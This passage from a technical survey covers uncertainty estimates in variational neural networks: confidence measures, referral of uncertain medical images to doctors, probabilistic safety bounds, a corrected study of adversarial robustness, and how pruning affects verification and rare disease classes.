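In the multiple-choice tests, the program converts the model's scores for the allowed answer tokens, such as A, B, C and D, into probabilities. These add up to 100% even if every listed answer is wrong, so they measure the model's confidence in each answer only relative to the others.

The same free-text answer can be worded in many ways, so the program has to decide when two answers agree. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, Zhang and colleagues generated answers from several draws, standardised the text, and used the share that matched as the confidence. DALorRA answered 66.9% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 0.052, and BLoB 64.4% with an ECE of 0.045. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well for both methods (AUROC of 82.1% and 81.9%).

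Cong and colleagues used multiple draws of a model's weights to improve its answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and took a majority vote over the final numbers of 32 generated solutions. Accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights and 68.7% with four draws of the weights. With 512 solutions from 64 draws, the gain was 3.7 points. Voting works here because each solution ends in one number that a program can compare.

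A long answer has no such number. A page of medical advice may contain thirty claims, and two draws may agree on most of them but word them differently, and contradict each other on one. Matching the text would count the two pages as different, and the probability of each page depends on its wording as well as its content. Wang and colleagues say that text generation needs further study, and Zhang and colleagues name open-ended answers as future work.

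Better matching would not help the method detect errors in the frozen weights. The distribution covers only the adapter, so all the draws share those weights and differ only in what fine-tuning added. If the original model learned a wrong date from its training text and fine-tuning did not correct it, every draw would probably repeat that date, and the method would then report high confidence in a false statement.

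## Using the estimates where errors are dangerous

An uncertainty estimate prevents harm only if high uncertainty changes what happens next. Usually the system compares each case's uncertainty score with a threshold and acts on the network's answer if the score is below it. Otherwise, it refers the case to a person, or stops if nobody can respond in time.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. Doctors review the 200 scans with the most uncertain predictions, which contain 70 of the errors. The 800 unreviewed scans contain the other 30, an error rate of 3.75%. Reviewing 200 scans at random would have caught about 20 errors and left the rate at about 10%.

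Then the hospital buys a new scanner and the number of errors rises to 300. If the same threshold still flags 200 scans and these contain 100 errors, the other 800 contain 200 errors, a rate of 25%. The score still beats random referral, which would catch about 60 errors. But the doctors' workload hasn't changed, so someone has to check a random sample of the accepted scans to detect the problem. A sample of 50 should contain about two errors before the change and 12 or 13 after it, which is a good reason to stop the system.

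One way to set the threshold is to compare the harm from a wrong answer with the cost of a review. If the harm is 50 times the cost, the system should refer every case with more than a 2% chance of error. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

Another method needs only a score that ranks cases sensibly. The user picks a target error rate and looks for a score threshold that meets it on held-out labelled data, allowing for chance. In the example, 30 errors in 800 cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5.1%, at 95% confidence. This narrowly misses a 5% target, so the user has to refer more cases.

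In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) applied this method to an ordinary 18-layer network with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The search covered 315 combinations of score, threshold and amount of held-out data. Testing that many makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so Gogulapati allowed each only 1/315 of the usual 5% chance of a false pass. With 1,000 held-out images and a target error rate of 5%, a threshold on the entropy score accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. At this strictness, proving an error rate below 5% takes at least 171 accepted held-out images, even if none of them are wrong.

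The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that reweighting the held-out data can restore it when only the mix of inputs has changed, but the user must know how much more or less common each kind of input has become. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that, without a correction, a threshold chosen on easy questions for a 10% error rate gave a 23.3% error rate on hard ones, while one chosen on hard questions rejected almost all the easy ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that classifiers with a reject option also became confidently wrong on cancer images from a different hospital.

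### Referral for diabetic eye disease

The most thorough test of referral with variational networks uses photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness. Patients with at least a moderate case should see a specialist. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained 50-layer networks on 35,126 photographs from the United States. They tested the networks on 42,670 more from the same source and on 2,929 from India, where the patients and cameras were different. They referred the photographs with the highest total uncertainty and scored each network on the rest.

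The table gives the AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. Function-space variational inference applies the KL term to the network's outputs instead of its weights.

| Method | US, none referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.4% | 94.9% | 92.2% | 80.1% | 55.4% |
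| Mean-field Gaussian | 83.3% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Function-space variational | 88.5% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 90.6% | 77.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 87.4% | 65.3% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 91.2% | 67.4% |

On the Indian photographs, referral made most of the networks worse. When the ordinary network kept only the 30% of photographs it was most certain about, it got 14.6% of them wrong, slightly more than the 13.8% it got wrong over the whole set. Using its uncertainty to choose which patients to refer was no better than choosing at random. The AUC without referral did not reveal this problem, because it was higher on the Indian photographs than on the American ones.

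The mean-field network was the only single network whose AUC improved with referral in India, where its accuracy rose from 84.1% to 92.7%. But it had the lowest AUC of the five on American photographs. When Band and colleagues trained on cases up to moderate severity and tested on severe ones, it made many mistakes with low uncertainty, including missed cases that would not have been referred to a specialist. A good result under one shift is therefore weak evidence of how a network will perform under another.

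Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, tested a less computationally demanding design that puts a mean-field Gaussian on only the last layer of a frozen, pre-trained retinal network. On DDR, a larger set of photographs, an ordinary last layer missed 188 of 844 diseased eyes and raised 199 false alarms. The variational layer chosen for sensitivity missed 129 and raised 307. Referring the most uncertain 20% of photographs left 72 missed cases and 194 false alarms among the rest.

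Lowering the decision threshold to 3% removed every miss, with or without a variational layer, but caused more than 900 false alarms among 1,034 healthy eyes. Mardhani gives no referral results for the ordinary layer on DDR, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weight distributions. Referral by epistemic uncertainty alone left 83 missed cases, compared with 72 for total uncertainty. The counts also match the validation set, which probably guided the choice of model, so they may overstate performance.

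Referral can also take account of which mistake would be worst. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split the epistemic uncertainty between the classes. Class $k$ contributes about

$$C_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[p_k]}$$

where the variance and the average run over draws of the weights. If two draws give "severe" 1% and 9%, and "healthy" 51% and 59%, the variances are equal, but "severe" contributes 11 times as much. On 39,970 retinal photographs, a fully variational network that referred cases by the contribution of the dangerous grades had 34.7% less selective risk, here the rate at which it passed dangerous cases as safe, than one that used the undivided epistemic uncertainty.

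### Proving that a region of inputs is safe

Referral tests sample the inputs a system might meet. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead covered every input in a region. For a region $T$ of inputs and a set $S$ of safe outputs, they defined

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \mathrm{Prob}_{w\sim q}\bigl(f^w(x)\in S \text{ for every } x\in T\bigr)$$

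This is the probability that a network drawn from the learned distribution gives a safe output everywhere in the region. Their algorithm computes a lower bound:

1. Draw a set of weights and put a box around it, so that each weight has a range of values.
2. Pass the ranges of inputs and weights through the network layer by layer, keeping the smallest and largest value each unit could take.
3. If every possible output is safe, keep the box.
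4. Repeat, merge overlapping boxes, and add up their probability under $q$.

A simple example is a network that multiplies its input by one Gaussian weight, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Its inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and outputs below 1 are safe. A box of weights from 0.3 to 0.7 gives outputs between 0.27 and 0.77, so every weight in the box is safe, and the box holds 95.4% of the probability. The true probability that the weight is safe is above 99.99%, because many weights outside the box are safe too.

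Large networks are much harder to verify. For a single box to hold 90% of the probability of a million independent weights, it has to extend about 5.3 standard deviations either side of the mean for every weight, and the network has to stay safe for every combination of weights inside the box.

Wicker and colleagues tested an aircraft collision-avoidance network with one hidden layer of 512 units. For four safety properties, such as never advising a descent in a given set of situations, the bounds were between 97.0% and 99.99%, and each took about two minutes or less to compute. On handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units had a bound above 90% for more than half of 100 test images. With 512 units per layer, or about 670,000 weights, the bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. However, the two-layer tests allowed each pixel to change by only 0.001.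 If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file.

The bound is proved for the approximate distribution $q$, so it may not hold for the true posterior. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, their difference has a true variance of 3.8 but a mean-field variance of 0.38. If the network is unsafe whenever the weights differ by more than 2, it is safe with probability 99.9% under the mean-field distribution but only 70% under the true posterior. Lowering the KL weight can also raise the bound by narrowing $q$, without any new evidence that the network is safe. Wicker and colleagues expect other approximations of the posterior to give different results.

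### Does averaging protect against attacks?

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) proved that this gradient averages to zero for an idealised Bayesian network, one that is large enough and has unlimited training data. The networks sampled from its posterior all agree on realistic inputs and differ only in directions that lead away from them. For every network whose loss rises in one of these directions, there is an equally probable one whose loss falls, so the gradients cancel and give the attacker no direction to follow.

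Their experiments on digits seemed to confirm this for both Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that errors in the code had weakened the attacks. The code twice applied the function that turns scores into probabilities, and numerical overflow set many gradients to zero. The table gives the accuracy on attacked digits before and after the correction.

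| Network | Attack | Carbone and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | one step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | one step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks. On CIFAR-10, the 40-step attack cut a mean-field network's accuracy from 94.8% to 5.3%, and an ordinary network's from 93.5% to 4.7%.

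An attacker can target the uncertainty as well, so referral doesn't solve the problem. Feng and colleagues took an equal mix of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones, and averaged accuracy over all rejection rates. Random rejection would score 50%. On digits, the mean-field network scored 20%, so it was mostly rejecting the clean images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% on digits but 41% on pictures of clothing.

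Feng and colleagues accept the theorem and dispute only the experiments. The two positions are compatible, since Carbone and colleagues had warned that nobody can tell how close a real network is to the ideal limit. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, so the dispute is settled for practical purposes. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) therefore adds explicit defences to variational networks during training.

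### Sparsity and verification

Sparsity has a well-supported benefit for exact verification, which proves that no input in a region changes the answer. Verifiers translate the network into equations and inequalities, and each zero weight removes a term. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) tested this on ordinary digit classifiers. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights made verification 135 times faster, and deleting small weights nearly halved the remaining time. The share of test digits proven robust rose from 19% to 89%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%.

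Removing whole units might help even more. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which concerns power grids, points out that each ReLU unit adds a binary variable to the verification problem, and these variables make it hard to solve.

Pruning should also tighten Wicker and colleagues' bound, because a deleted weight has no range of values to propagate through the network. But part of that improvement would come from discarding uncertainty about the weight, so a higher bound after pruning doesn't necessarily mean a safer network.

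The evidence that sparse networks are easier to inspect is weaker. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* says they are, because only the strongest connections remain, but does not test this. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested a common inspection tool, heat maps that mark the parts of a medical image that influenced a diagnosis. After magnitude pruning to 95% sparsity, at least 99% of the gradients used to make the maps were close to zero, and the maps became faint or diffuse. Gradient-based pruning before fine-tuning preserved the maps much better. The magnitude-pruned networks were not retrained, which probably explains part of the difference.

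### Pruning harms rare classes most

Average accuracy can hide which cases compression harms. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) counted the ImageNet categories whose accuracy changed significantly relative to the average. It found 170 of 1,000 at 50% sparsity, 372 at 70% and 637 at 90%, including some categories that improved. The harm was less uneven when weights were stored with fewer bits instead of being deleted.

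In medicine, pruning tends to reduce performance most on rare diseases. Khalid and colleagues used four methods to prune networks for chest X-rays and skin lesions. In general, the fewer training examples a condition had, the less pruning it took for performance on that condition to fall by a fifth. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) likewise linked the uneven effects of pruning to class imbalance and class complexity.

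These studies used ordinary networks, but pruning a variational network by signal-to-noise ratio should also favour common classes, because the ratio grows with the square root of the number of examples that depend on a weight. In the X-ray data, 44,625 training images showed no disease and 88 showed the rarest finding, air in the middle of the chest. Suppose that deleting one weight would raise the loss on each "no disease" image by 0.025 nats, and deleting another would do the same for each image of the rare finding. By the earlier formula for pruning damage, the weights' ratios are about 47 and 2.1, so the rare finding's weight would be pruned first.

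If pruning deletes 100 such weights and their effects add up, the log probability of the right diagnosis falls by 2.5 nats for each patient with the rare finding, which makes that probability about twelve times smaller. Averaged over all 78,506 training images, the loss is only 0.003 nats. Pruning also removes the spread of the deleted weights, so the network's uncertainty may be too low to trigger a referral for these patients.

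*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) traces the uneven drop in accuracy to differences between groups in the gradients and curvature of the loss, and reports that a simple retraining method removes most of it. Even after retraining, each rare condition needs a separate test with enough labelled cases. If a pruned network makes no mistakes on 59 patients with a condition, the result shows only that its error rate is below 5%, at 95% confidence.
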